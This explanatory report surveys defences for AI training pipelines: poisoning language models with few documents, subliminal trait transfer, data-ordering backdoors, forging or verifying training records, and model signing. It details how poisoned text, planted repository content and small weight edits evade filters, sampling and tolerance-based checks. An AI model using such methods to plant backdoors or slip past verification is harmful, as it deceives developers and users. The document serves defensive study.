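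The agencies offer less help with checking whether the data are harmless. They recommend software that removes statistically unusual items and suggest that users ask suppliers to certify their data as free from known compromised material. A supplier who has not discovered the poison can honestly sign such a certificate. General web crawls have no curated original to hash, so the agencies suggest trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different sites. They advise organisations not to use such data for now if they cannot check them properly. Few developers of large language models could follow that advice, because most of their training text comes from the web. The agencies concede that filtering out malicious data at this scale is a "best-effort endeavor".

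Another suggested defense is to add more clean data, outnumbering the poisoned examples until the model "forgets" them. This suggestion assumes that the poisoned examples are few, but later experiments cast doubt on it even then.

### How few poisoned documents are enough

Researchers had usually described poisoning attacks by the share of the training data that the attacker controls, such as 0.1%. If attacks require a fixed share, large models are safer, because 0.1% of a huge dataset is more text than most attackers could plant. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption in the largest experiments of their kind up to that time. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

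They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset. They trained three models for every combination, 72 in total.

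Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a short trigger and several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when text looks random, and considered the attack successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

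The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. That model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest ones, but the extra text gave it no noticeable protection. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution.

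The pattern also held in other settings. When the team resumed training Pythia, an existing model with 6.9 billion weights, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples) so that a trigger would make it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. When they taught OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo the language switch, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80% over the same range of dataset sizes.

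Further training on clean data after the poisoning slowly weakened the backdoor in Pythia, and in Llama enough of it reduced the attack's success almost to zero. A developer may therefore do better to finish with a long training run on data of known origin than to mix more clean text into a poisoned dataset, which should bring little benefit.

These results do not show that 250 web pages can corrupt a commercial chatbot. The researchers chose gibberish and an unexpected change of language because both are easy to measure during training, but few attackers would want either. A backdoor that plants subtle bugs in code might need many more examples. Further training before a model's release may also remove the backdoors. Souly and colleagues simulated this stage for the language switch by training the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples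 cut the attack's success rate to below 30%, and for Pythia the training nearly eliminated it.

That test favoured the defender, however, because the corrective examples targeted the behaviour the attacker had planted. Other evidence is mixed. Souly and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which backdoors that made models produce gibberish survived safety training, but backdoors that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not. They also cite Hubinger and colleagues, who found that backdoors persisted more in larger models, although those backdoors were inserted after the initial training.

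Banerjee and Aarne say the result suggests that a small number of documents can poison a language model of any size. This extrapolation is reasonable, but the largest model tested had 13 billion weights, and many commercial models are much larger. Banerjee and Aarne also describe a real case from 2025, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories. The developers of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model, trained it on this text, and users could then bypass the model's safety restrictions. The case suggests that planted text can still affect a model after a commercial developer's whole training process.

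### Looking for 250 documents among 500 million

If the attacker needs a fixed number of documents instead of a fixed share, random inspection becomes harder as datasets grow. Suppose a dataset has N documents, K of them poisoned, and an inspector reads n documents picked at random. Each poisoned document has a chance of n/N of being in the sample. The chance that the sample contains none of them is therefore approximately

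(1 − n/N)^K.

For a 95% chance of meeting at least one, this has to equal 0.05, which gives

n = N × (1 − 0.05^(1/K)).

With N = 500 million and K = 250, the inspector has to read about 6 million documents. At one minute each, that would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work for one person. The table compares this with the older assumption that an attacker needs 0.1% of the data.

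| Documents in the dataset | Sample needed if 250 are poisoned | Sample needed if 0.1% are poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 60,000 | 3,000 |
| 50 million | 600,000 | 3,000 |
| 500 million | 6 million | 3,000 |
| 5 billion | 60 million | 3,000 |

The inspector also has to recognise a poisoned document on seeing it. If the inspector recognises only one in ten, the sample needed from 500 million documents rises from 6 million to about 60 million.

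Finding one poisoned document may be enough to find the rest. All the poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' main experiment contained the same trigger, so an inspector who noticed it could search the whole dataset for it. An attacker can make this harder by using a less obvious trigger. Souly and colleagues cite backdoors triggered by a writing style or sentence structure, which give an inspector no fixed phrase to search for.

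### Filters

Software can check every document, which removes the sampling problem. The base-rate problem that Axelsson described for intrusion alarms is also less serious here, because the developer can delete every suspicious document without investigating it. Losing some clean documents usually does little harm.

Suppose a hypothetical filter catches 90% of poisoned documents and wrongly removes 1% of harmless ones. If 250 of 500 million documents were poisoned, it would delete about 5 million harmless documents and leave 25 poisoned ones. Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, so the filter would probably defeat it, even though only about one in 22,000 deleted documents would be poisoned. But the attacker could get 250 poisoned documents past the filter by planting 2,500.

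The attacker could also write documents that pass the filter. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, the intelligence operatives break into the developer's systems and learn how its filters work before they plant anything. The share of poisoned documents that a filter catches depends on what they look like. Several hundred random tokens in a row are easy to detect because they are unlike normal writing. Plausible code with a subtle security flaw resembles a lot of ordinary code, so a filter strict enough to remove it might also remove much of the useful data.

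Filters have a poor record even with material that nobody tried to hide. Carlini and colleagues cite a study that found pornographic and racist content in LAION-400M, and another that found hate speech in filtered web text. Souly and colleagues warn that real data are full of anomalies, so searching for them produces false alarms. They also cite Bouaziz and colleagues, who taught a model to give a chosen response to a secret prompt. Neither the prompt nor the response was in the training data, so a search for either would have found nothing.

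### Traits that no reader can see

Cloud and colleagues (2025) went further, using training data that seemed to have no meaningful content. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment, repeat it and dispute how general it is.

1. The experimenters instruct a language model, the teacher, to love cats and to think about them all the time.
2. They ask the teacher to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
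3. They discard every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on the numbers that remain. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

In some cases, the student names cats far more often than it did before, an effect Cloud and colleagues call subliminal learning. The filter in the third step is about as strict as a content filter can be, and a person who read all 10,000 examples would find only numbers.

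The signal is still in the data. Nief and colleagues cite work by Schrodi and colleagues, who traced it to digits where the student would have predicted something other than the teacher's choice. When they excluded those digits from training, the effect disappeared. This sanitised the data successfully, but it requires comparing the two models' predictions, and a developer who downloads a file of numbers may not know which model produced it.

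Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. Many developers fine-tune models by a cheap method called LoRA, which leaves each original weight matrix W₀ alone and adds a small correction to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

Training adjusts only the two narrow matrices B and A. Their shared dimension r, the rank, limits how complex the correction can be, and α sets its strength. In experiments on Qwen2.5, a 7-billion-weight model from Alibaba, the preference for cats transferred most strongly at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. The transfer weakened or vanished at much lower or higher ranks, and it disappeared when all the weights were adjusted directly.

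The preference also depended on whether the prompt included the standard opening instruction used in training. Before fine-tuning, wolves appeared in 8.9% of the student's answers. After fine-tuning at rank 32, they appeared in 50.4% of answers with that instruction but only 12.9% without it.

An attacker would probably find this channel unreliable, but Nief and colleagues could test their explanation only on models with public weights. Cloud and colleagues had obtained the effect reliably with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's own service, and OpenAI does not disclose the service's method. Nief and colleagues also transmitted only harmless preferences for animals, trees and bands, so their experiments do not show whether the channel could carry a complex malicious behaviour.

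The fragility of the effect matters less for data checks than the fact that it occurs at all. An inspector who judges each document by its visible content cannot rule out that training on it will be harmful. The outcome also depends on the model, the training method and how the model generalises, and models can generalise in surprising ways even from narrow, readable data.

### Limiting what undetected poison can do

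Another approach is to accept that some poison will get through and limit its effect. The security agencies recommend, in general terms, combining the predictions of several models, since poison may affect only some of them. This helps only if the models don't all train on the same data, because otherwise one poisoned document could influence all of them.

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) presents a certified defence against poisoned training data, meaning one with a mathematical guarantee. It divides the training data into parts and trains one model on each. A fixed rule, such as a hash of the example, assigns each example to a part, so an attacker who inserts one example cannot change where the others go. To classify a new input, each model predicts a label, and the most common label becomes the output.

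Each inserted example can affect only the one model that trains on it. In the worst case it moves that model's vote from the winning answer to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the winner has a votes and the runner-up has b, the answer cannot change as long as the number of poisoned examples p satisfies

p < (a − b)/2.

Suppose 1,000 models, each trained on a separate part of the data, classify a picture, and 600 vote for "stop sign", 300 for "speed limit" and the rest for other signs. If an attacker adds 149 poisoned examples, "stop sign" still wins by at least 451 votes to 449, whatever the examples contain, but 150 could force a tie. Altering an existing example can count as two poisoned examples, because the altered version may land in a different part and affect a second model.

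This method works without anyone recognising the poison, so it would not matter that subliminal signals are invisible. It counts as prevention even though the poison enters the training data, because the poison does not change the certified answer. However, the guarantee covers one input at a time. If the vote on another picture is 510 to 490, the guarantee for that picture holds only up to nine poisoned examples.

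The guarantee from voting among models also covers only small attacks. To withstand 250 poisoned examples, the winning prediction needs a lead of more than 500 votes, and even a unanimous vote among 1,000 models tolerates no more than 499 poisoned examples. An attacker who spends $60 on expired domains controls about 41,000 images in LAION-400M, so hash checks would have to reject most of those images before the guarantee could apply.

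The main drawback is lower accuracy, since each model learns from a small fraction of the data. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 50,000 training images in ten categories. Dividing them among 1,000 models leaves each with 50 images, about five per category. Levine and Feizi could guarantee at least half of the test answers against more than 500 inserted images on handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10. The owner also has to run every model for each prediction.

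The method depends on classification, where the models choose from a short list of answers, so many of them can pick the same one. A thousand language models might all answer a question well but in different words, and no answer would win a majority. The models could vote on one token at a time, but each would have to learn the language from a thousandth of the text, and the guarantee for a whole answer would be only as strong as the guarantee for the token with the narrowest winning margin.

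## Can a training run be verified after the fact?

A clean dataset offers little assurance if nobody can confirm that the model was trained on it. An attacker who controls the training computers could add examples during the run, or replace the finished weights, without touching the checked dataset. In conventional software, a reproducible build would expose this kind of substitution. Cesarano and Monperrus explain why models lack an equivalent by distinguishing symbolic artifacts from trained ones.

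Symbolic artifacts, such as training scripts and configuration files, contain logic that someone wrote. People can read them, compare two versions line by line or regenerate them from source. The behaviour of trained artifacts, such as model weights, comes from data and a partly random process, and inspecting the numbers does not reveal it. A hash of the weights does not show how they were made.

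For example, suppose an attacker takes over a legitimate training system and produces a backdoored model. The system signs the result as usual, so the attestation is valid. A suspicious customer could repeat the training on clean computers and would almost certainly get a different hash, but the same would have happened if the model had no backdoor. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that training is "inherently non-reproducible". More recent engineering suggests this claim is too strong, but it describes most past training runs well.

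### Why repeating a run gives a different model

The main cause is rounding. A computer stores each number with a fixed number of digits and rounds the result of every addition to fit. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, so it can represent 16,777,216 and 16,777,218 but not the whole number between them. The total of three numbers can then depend on the order of addition:

(16,777,216 + 1) + 1 = 16,777,216

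16,777,216 + (1 + 1) = 16,777,218

In the first line, the computer rounds each sum back down and loses both 1s.

A training step involves a huge number of additions on graphics processors (GPUs), which split each sum into parts and work on them at the same time. The order of the additions can depend on which part finishes first, how many GPUs share the work, and which method the software finds fastest in speed tests. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) ran the same 8-billion-weight language model on four GPUs instead of two. This changed some of the tokens the model predicted, even before any training, and 18 times as many changed with a compact 4-bit number format as with the usual 16-bit one.

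Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so small differences grow. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 78,000 steps, then repeated the run with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. The two final sets of weights were about 95% as far apart as those of two models trained independently. When they repeated only one step, the difference was about 0.1% of the distance between independently trained models.

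According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), differences this small can also, on their own, lead two runs to produce meaningfully different models, and a retrained model may get individual examples wrong that the original got right.

### Checking a run in short segments

Jia and colleagues proposed checking a training run in pieces, because a verifier can repeat a few steps almost exactly but not a whole run. The proposal was mainly meant for ownership disputes. Someone with a stolen model has the final weights but no record of the training, and faking a record should take at least as much work as training a model honestly.

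The trainer has to keep this record during the run, since nobody can reconstruct it later. It contains:

- the weights after every k steps, known as checkpoints;
- the index numbers of the examples used in each step;
- a cryptographic fingerprint of those examples, so that the trainer cannot substitute others later;
- the training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights.

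The verifier then works through the record as follows.

1. Check that the starting weights look like random numbers from the distribution the trainer claims to have used. If the trainer started from an existing model, ask for a proof of that model's training too.
2. Measure how far the weights moved between consecutive checkpoints, and choose the largest moves in each pass through the data.
3. Load the checkpoint W_t at the start of a chosen segment and repeat the next k steps with the recorded examples and settings. Call the result W′_{t+k}.
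4. Accept the segment if

d(W′_{t+k}, W_{t+k}) ≤ δ,

where d measures the distance between two sets of weights and δ is a tolerance.

The verifier needs a tolerance because even an honest segment will not reproduce exactly. The tolerance has to be larger than rounding differences and much smaller than the distance between unrelated models. The verifier chooses the largest moves because honest training usually proceeds in small steps, so a forger's shortcuts are more likely to show up as jumps.

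Checking only some segments of a training run can save a lot of computation. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, each pass through the data took 390 steps. If the trainer saved the weights every 39 steps and the verifier repeated one of the ten segments in each pass, verification would take about a tenth of the original computation. Storage could be a bigger problem for a large model. The same schedule produces 2,000 checkpoints over 200 passes, which would fill 52 terabytes for a model with 13 billion weights stored at two bytes each.

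### Why the tolerance is a weakness

The tolerance that lets honest trainers pass verification can also let forged records pass. Researchers soon produced such forgeries with less computation than honest training requires. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) presented forgeries that needed less computation than earlier ones and worked across different verification settings. This was a concession, because most of the original method's inventors worked on the paper.

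Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can build a provably robust version of the method without a better understanding of optimisation in deep learning. Setting the tolerance well requires a precise model of how rounding noise affects training, and no such model exists. Researchers also don't know whether having the final weights makes it easier to construct a plausible training path to them. Proving that it doesn't would mean solving open problems in learning theory.

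Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, are more optimistic about detecting one kind of forgery, in which the trainer falsely claims that a step used different examples. They trained four small models, the largest with 5.7 million weights, and repeated the steps to measure how much honest results varied. When existing attacks replaced every example in a step, their errors were at least 10,000 times the largest honest error in 32-bit arithmetic. A verifier who had measured the honest variation could easily detect these forgeries.

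The margin between forged and honest errors was narrower when an attack replaced only one example in a hundred and the training used a less precise 16-bit format. The errors were then sometimes about the same size.

Suliman and colleagues also show how a strict tolerance can lead a verifier to reject an honest trainer. A verifier who repeats steps on one type of GPU might see errors of about 10⁻⁸ and set the tolerance there. If the trainer used another type, the error could be as large as 10⁻⁶ even though the training was honest, a hundred times the limit. The verifier therefore needs to know which hardware the trainer used, and preferably to have access to it.

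### Which data went into the model?

A regulator may care less about who trained a model than about whether the developer has disclosed all the training data. Forgery is harder to rule out here, because a dishonest developer may be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the original run. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents a protocol for this situation, called proof of training data. The developer gives a trusted verifier the data, code, settings and checkpoints, and the verifier applies several tests.

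One part of the protocol limits the developer's freedom to invent a different dataset afterwards. Training software generates its random choices, including the starting weights and the order of the data, from a number called a seed. Choi and colleagues require the developer to calculate the seed from the data:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(d_a) ∘ r).

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to d_a are the training examples, ∘ joins the hashes end to end, and r is a number the developer picks to allow several experiments on the same data. Changing a single character in one example changes the seed and therefore the order of the whole dataset. To claim to have trained on a different dataset, a developer would have to find one whose prescribed order fits the existing checkpoints, and the only known way to do this is by guessing.

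Another test relies on the fact that language models briefly memorise what they have just trained on. For an example d and a checkpoint W, Choi and colleagues define memorisation as

M(d, W) = (average loss on held-out examples) − (loss on d),

where loss is the measure of error that training reduces. M usually peaks at the first checkpoint after the model trains on d. If the developer invents a checkpoint, the peak is missing. This test requires no retraining and works on a sample of 1% of the data.

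The verifier also looks for unusually large changes between checkpoints and reruns any suspicious segments. Choi and colleagues tried the tests on a 124-million-weight version of OpenAI's GPT-2, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps.

| What the developer conceals | What revealed it |
|---|---|
| The record switches partway to a different training run | A jump in the weights, and no trace of memorisation of the earlier data |
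| Artificial checkpoints smooth over such a jump | No memorisation peak at those checkpoints |
| The model never trained on some of the reported data | Too many examples with little or no rise in memorisation |
| One segment includes unreported data | An unusually large change in the weights, which retraining confirmed |

The new tests add about 1.3% to the compute used for the original training, not counting any retraining. The memorisation effect was clearer in larger models, at least up to the billion-weight version of Pythia.

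The main gap is small additions of unreported data. The memorisation test can't find them, because the verifier does not have the examples to test. The smallest addition in the experiments was 5% of one segment, or about 25 million tokens. Souly and colleagues' backdoor took only 250 documents, or roughly 420,000 tokens, about a sixtieth as much. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect backdoors inserted through a little extra data or small direct edits to the weights. It also does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, because nobody knows the data before the run begins.

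### Clean data in a harmful order

A complete list of the training data wouldn't be enough to verify a training run, because the order of the examples also affects the result. Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0, and each example moves it halfway towards a target value. There are two examples, with targets of 1 and 0. If the example with target 1 comes first, the weight moves to 0.5 and then back to 0.25. In the opposite order, the weight stays at 0 and then moves to 0.5, so the same data produce a final weight twice as large.

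Real training shuffles the data so that the effects of its order roughly cancel out. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker who controls the shuffling can slow down training, wipe out what the model has learned or plant a backdoor without altering or adding any examples.

In one experiment on CIFAR-10, an attacker with access to the weights chose which clean, correctly labelled images the model saw at each step. The resulting backdoor worked 91% of the time on average, compared with 99% for a conventional attack with altered images. When the attacker had no access to the weights, the average was 68%. Every image in the two clean-image attacks would have passed a hash check and careful human inspection.

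A useful record therefore has to include the data order and the random seeds, especially since an attacker may also be able to hide a backdoor in the random numbers. Jia and colleagues' record includes the order, but a malicious trainer could choose a harmful order, record it truthfully and pass verification. Choi and colleagues' rule for calculating the seed removes most of this freedom to choose, although a trainer could still try many values of r and keep the one with the most useful result.

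### Making a run repeat exactly

If a training run could be reproduced bit for bit, the verifier would no longer need a tolerance. It could compare the hashes of two checkpoints, and any mismatch would indicate an error or an attack.

Verifying a training run by repeating it is now feasible on a single type of hardware. In Jia and colleagues' 2021 experiments, repeated CIFAR-10 runs produced models that were about 95% as far apart as unrelated models. Using the deterministic settings of a standard software library reduced this only to 57%, slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. In 2024, Suliman and colleagues found no difference when they used deterministic settings and repeated training steps on the same GPU with the same software.

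The speed penalty of deterministic training has been a major obstacle. *DASH* (2026) reports that deterministic settings can reduce training throughput by up to 37.9%, and describes a better way to schedule the work, which makes one of the slowest parts up to 1.28 times as fast. It also reports that companies increasingly adopt deterministic training as standard.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek describes the most ambitious example in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on its large language model of that name. The company claims its software is deterministic from initial training through to use, with "minimal performance overhead". It says it did this for debugging and stability, not to let outsiders check the training.

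*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) cites such progress to argue that exact reproducibility is a tractable engineering problem, contrary to Cesarano and Monperrus's view. Its slowdown figures come from running finished models, where one team reduced the slowdown from about 61.5% to about 34%. These results are encouraging, but training is harder to reproduce exactly because it runs much longer and each step depends on all the earlier ones.

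An outside verifier may also have different hardware from the trainer. Fixing the order of addition is then not enough, because different manufacturers' chips round intermediate results differently. Rhyner and colleagues avoid the problem by calculating sums exactly and rounding only once, at the end. In the earlier example, this gives 16,777,218 whatever the order. Exact sums are normally slow, but the researchers found that with 4-bit inputs, the usual 24 binary digits give an exact answer for 99.2% of the results in matrix multiplications. Their software identifies many of these cases with little computation and uses slower arithmetic for the rest.

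With this method, 200 steps of training on an 8-billion-weight model gave identical results on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs. This was a short test, since a full training run may have hundreds of thousands of steps. Each step took 11.8% to 60.5% longer for models with 8 to 14 billion weights, and the slowdown was somewhat greater for small inputs. Rhyner and colleagues also describe an earlier system, OPEN-1B by Donaghy and colleagues, which lets a third party replay training on different hardware. It takes 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as ordinary 16-bit training.

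Exact replay still requires the verifier to redo the whole computation. Choi and colleagues note that a government that repeated every training run would need to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. Repeating a random sample of segments takes less computation but may miss a brief intervention. If an attacker tampers with only one of 1,000 segments, a verifier who repeats 50 at random has a 5% chance of finding it and would have to repeat 950 to have a 95% chance.

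### Proofs that do not require repeating the run

Hardware attestation could let a verifier check a training run without repeating it. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and can sign a statement about which program ran inside it. A verifier who trusts the processor and its manufacturer can then check the signature. Cesarano and Monperrus consider this promising, but say it does not yet exist at the scale of the largest training runs.

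One proposal is to rely less on attestation. Preparing the data, saving the weights and quantising them can all be deterministic, so other people can repeat those stages and compare hashes. Only the training would then need a signed statement about the process.

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. It lets a trainer convince a verifier that a calculation gave a particular result without revealing secret inputs such as the weights or the data. The verifier doesn't have to repeat the calculation and can sometimes check the proof in less than a second, but producing the proof takes much more computation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes training as substantially harder to prove than using a finished model, because training takes much longer and often involves randomness.

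Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that Kaizen, a system that proves each step of training, needs about 15 minutes per step for a fairly small image classifier. At that rate, proving a run as long as Jia and colleagues' 78,000 steps would take more than two years.

Proving a training run takes far less time if the proof covers only a small part of the model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) restricts training to small LoRA matrices added to the model. Proving one step took about 17 seconds at rank 8 and 31 seconds at rank 16, so 10,000 steps at rank 8 would take about 47 hours. A laptop could check the final proof in under a fifth of a second. However, the proof covers only the fine-tuning, so even a valid proof would not reveal a backdoor that was already in the original model.

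Liang and colleagues' method proves a model's performance rather than its training, although their title calls it a proof of training. The trainer first commits to a set of weights by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of them, so it can't change them afterwards. The auditor then chooses some test text, and the trainer proves how well the committed model performs on it. Proving the parts of the calculation that the researchers measured took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion.

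This stops a trainer from swapping in a better model for the test or tuning the model to the test text. It doesn't show which data or training process produced the weights. Like the accuracy test in *BadNets*, it can also miss a backdoor whose trigger the auditor doesn't know.

### An honest run on bad data

Suppose these difficulties were solved and a verifier could confirm an entire training run at no cost. The verifier would then know that

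W = T(D, M, s),

where W is the finished set of weights, T the training procedure, D the data in their recorded order, M the settings and s the random seeds. This would rule out a swapped weights file, unreported data and interference during the run. If somebody later found poison in the data, the record would also show which checkpoints came before it, so the developer could resume training from one of those.

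But the equation would also hold for a harmful model. If an attacker added Gu and colleagues' stickered stop signs to the dataset before anyone hashed it, an honest trainer would produce the backdoored classifier. Every segment of the training run would reproduce exactly, and a zero-knowledge proof of the run would be valid.

A model can learn something harmful from data that nobody tampered with, so there may be no attacker. Unlike someone reading a compiler's source code, a reviewer who read all of D, M and s would still have to run the model to find out how it behaves, and could try only a small fraction of the inputs it might receive.

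## What does a signed model guarantee?

Model signing lets a company that downloads a model check that it received the files the developer released. It uses the same hashes and digital signatures that publishers use for ordinary software. The company usually still can't verify how the developer trained the model.

The main open standard is the Model Signing specification from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which reached version 1.0 in April 2025. Sigstore, an open-source project that provides tools for signing software, introduced software for signing and verifying models in *Taming the Wild West of ML*. Sigstore developed it with OpenSSF, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer.

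### From files to signature

A published model is usually a folder containing the weights, configuration files and a tokenizer. Signing and checking the folder takes five steps.

1. The publisher's software hashes every file.
2. It writes a manifest, a list that pairs each file's path with its hash.
3. The publisher signs the manifest, so that one signature covers the whole folder. As Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains, the signature goes into a separate file next to the model.
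4. If the publisher uses Sigstore's "keyless" option, they log in with an existing online account instead of looking after a private key. Sigstore ties the signature to that account and records it in a public transparency log, like those for website certificates.
5. The user's software checks that the signature is valid and comes from the expected signer. According to the documentation for *model-signing 1.1.1*, it then hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the manifest.

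Publishers can also use their own keys or certificates, which suits networks with no connection to the public log.

In symbols, let f₁ to fₙ be the released files, p₁ to pₙ their paths and H the hash function. The manifest is

m = {(p₁, H(f₁)), …, (pₙ, H(fₙ))}.

A user who receives files g₁ to gₙ accepts them only if the signature on m is valid and H(gᵢ) = H(fᵢ) for every i. In practice, nobody can find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so matching hashes mean that gᵢ = fᵢ. The check therefore guarantees that the user has the same bytes the signer released, provided that nobody has stolen the signer's key or account.

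Like a matching hash, a valid signature is no evidence that the training was clean. *Sentry*, a 2025 paper by Gan and Ghodsi, mentions an intern who sabotaged internal models at ByteDance. Signatures could expose an employee who altered a model after its release, but not one who interfered with its training.

A model with a valid signature can also be the wrong model. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, points out that an attacker who controls the storage can substitute an older model from the same signer, perhaps one with a known flaw, or a different model. Users should specify the model and version they expect as well as the signer. A stricter option is to specify the hash of one exact release.

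Some large publishers have adopted signing. NVIDIA signs all the models it publishes in NGC, its online catalogue, according to a July 2025 company post cited by Liu and Tsai. Verification is less widely adopted. Kliukovkin reports that enforcing signatures when a system loads a model still requires manual setup. Red Hat distributes a tool that adds this check to selected models on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines.

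### The file people run is often not the signed one

Developers sign the full-precision weights, but people who run a language model on their own computers typically use a quantised copy, often one that somebody else made. The copy's hash differs from the hash in the developer's manifest, so the developer's signature can't show whether the copy is faithful. Whoever made the copy can sign it, but they could also sign a backdoored copy. To check that the copy was made from the original weights, someone has to repeat the quantisation and compare the results.

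Liu and Tsai investigated how often an outsider could do this. In August 2026 they took the 200 most downloaded repositories with GGUF files on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. GGUF is the format used by llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on personal computers. Two repositories had no suitable weights file, which left 198.

An exact rebuild requires the source weights, the same version of the quantisation software and the same build environment (compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings). Many quantised models also depend on a calibration file, which records how much each weight affects the model's output.

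None of the 198 repositories recorded all of this. The source weights and any calibration file were available for up to 148 of them. But only 19 model cards (the descriptions that accompany the files) listed the llama.cpp release, and the GGUF file format has no field for the build environment.

This result measures record keeping, and some of the files can be reproduced anyway. A verifier can try likely settings until the hashes match, which would work for at least three of the 198. Liu and Tsai did not determine the true number because that would require trying to rebuild every model.

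They did try to rebuild the 4-bit and 8-bit versions of the model in each of four repositories from one publisher. Each repository also supplied the source weights and the calibration file. Using only the information on the model cards, they reproduced one of the eight files. The cards had left out two settings.

One was the recipe for individual blocks of weights. The cards described the 4-bit files as "Q4_K_M", a standard mix of mostly 4-bit weights, but for three of the four models the publisher had used a different mix, with some blocks at higher precision. Liu and Tsai could read the actual recipe from the published files.

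The other was how the computer rounds when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Some builds round after each operation and others only at the end. Suppose a computer keeps two significant digits and calculates 1.3 × 1.3 − 1.6. Rounding the product from 1.69 to 1.7 first gives 0.10, while rounding only at the end gives 0.09.

Such small differences can change the stored weights. The software stores each group of weights as small whole numbers with a shared scale, and searches for the scale that gives the smallest error. When two scales are almost equally good, rounding can change which one the software picks, which also changes the whole numbers.

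The table shows how many of the eight files Liu and Tsai rebuilt exactly on x86 processors, which are common in PCs and servers, and on an Apple arm64 processor.

| Information used | Exact on x86 | Exact on arm64 |
|---|---|---|
| Model card only | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Card and recipe | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Card, recipe and rounding after each operation | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The x86 build already rounded after each operation, so the last setting made no difference there. The file that failed on both processors came from an older llama.cpp release, which adapts its code to the machine that compiles it. Liu and Tsai tried six builds, and none reproduced the file. The other two failures on arm64 came from blocks of zeros that the two processors store as different bytes, although the numbers are the same.

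Anyone rebuilding the model also needs the publisher's own calibration file. The values in a file recalculated from the same text typically differed by about 0.005%, which was enough to change 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights.

These results show that exact rebuilding is possible, but they do not establish that it would work for seven-eighths of the models on Hugging Face, because this publisher discloses more than most. Liu and Tsai also rebuilt both files of an IBM model exactly, but the same publisher had quantised it.

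### Why a near match is not enough

If every honest rebuild with the stated settings gives the same file, the verifier can require an exact match, as with an exactly repeatable training run. The verifier then doesn't have to trade false alarms against missed attacks, and one honest rebuilder is enough to expose a copy that was not built as stated.

If honest rebuilds differ, the verifier has to allow some tolerance, as in Jia and colleagues' checks on training. Liu and Tsai measured how much tampering such a tolerance could hide in a 1.5-billion-weight model. Changing the rounding method altered 0.22% of the weights, and half of those moved by less than 0.014 standard deviations. Changing a 4-bit number by one step usually moved a weight about 20 times as far. A verifier could look for tampering by counting weights that moved by more than 0.1 standard deviations.

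The test worked fairly well against random edits. If the verifier knew which two build environments to compare, it reliably detected edits to 0.02% of the weights. If it had to allow for five different pairs of environments, it detected edits only when they reached about 0.2% of the weights, so an attacker could make about two million edits without being detected.

A targeted attack needed to change far fewer weights. A language model gives every possible next token a score, which depends partly on a row of weights for that token. Liu and Tsai made small edits to a single row to raise one token's score. The model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", although no weight had moved by more than 0.1 standard deviations. The attack worked on two of the three prompts they tried. The statistical test missed the attack because the test measures the size of the edits, not their effect.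 A hash comparison would have caught it.

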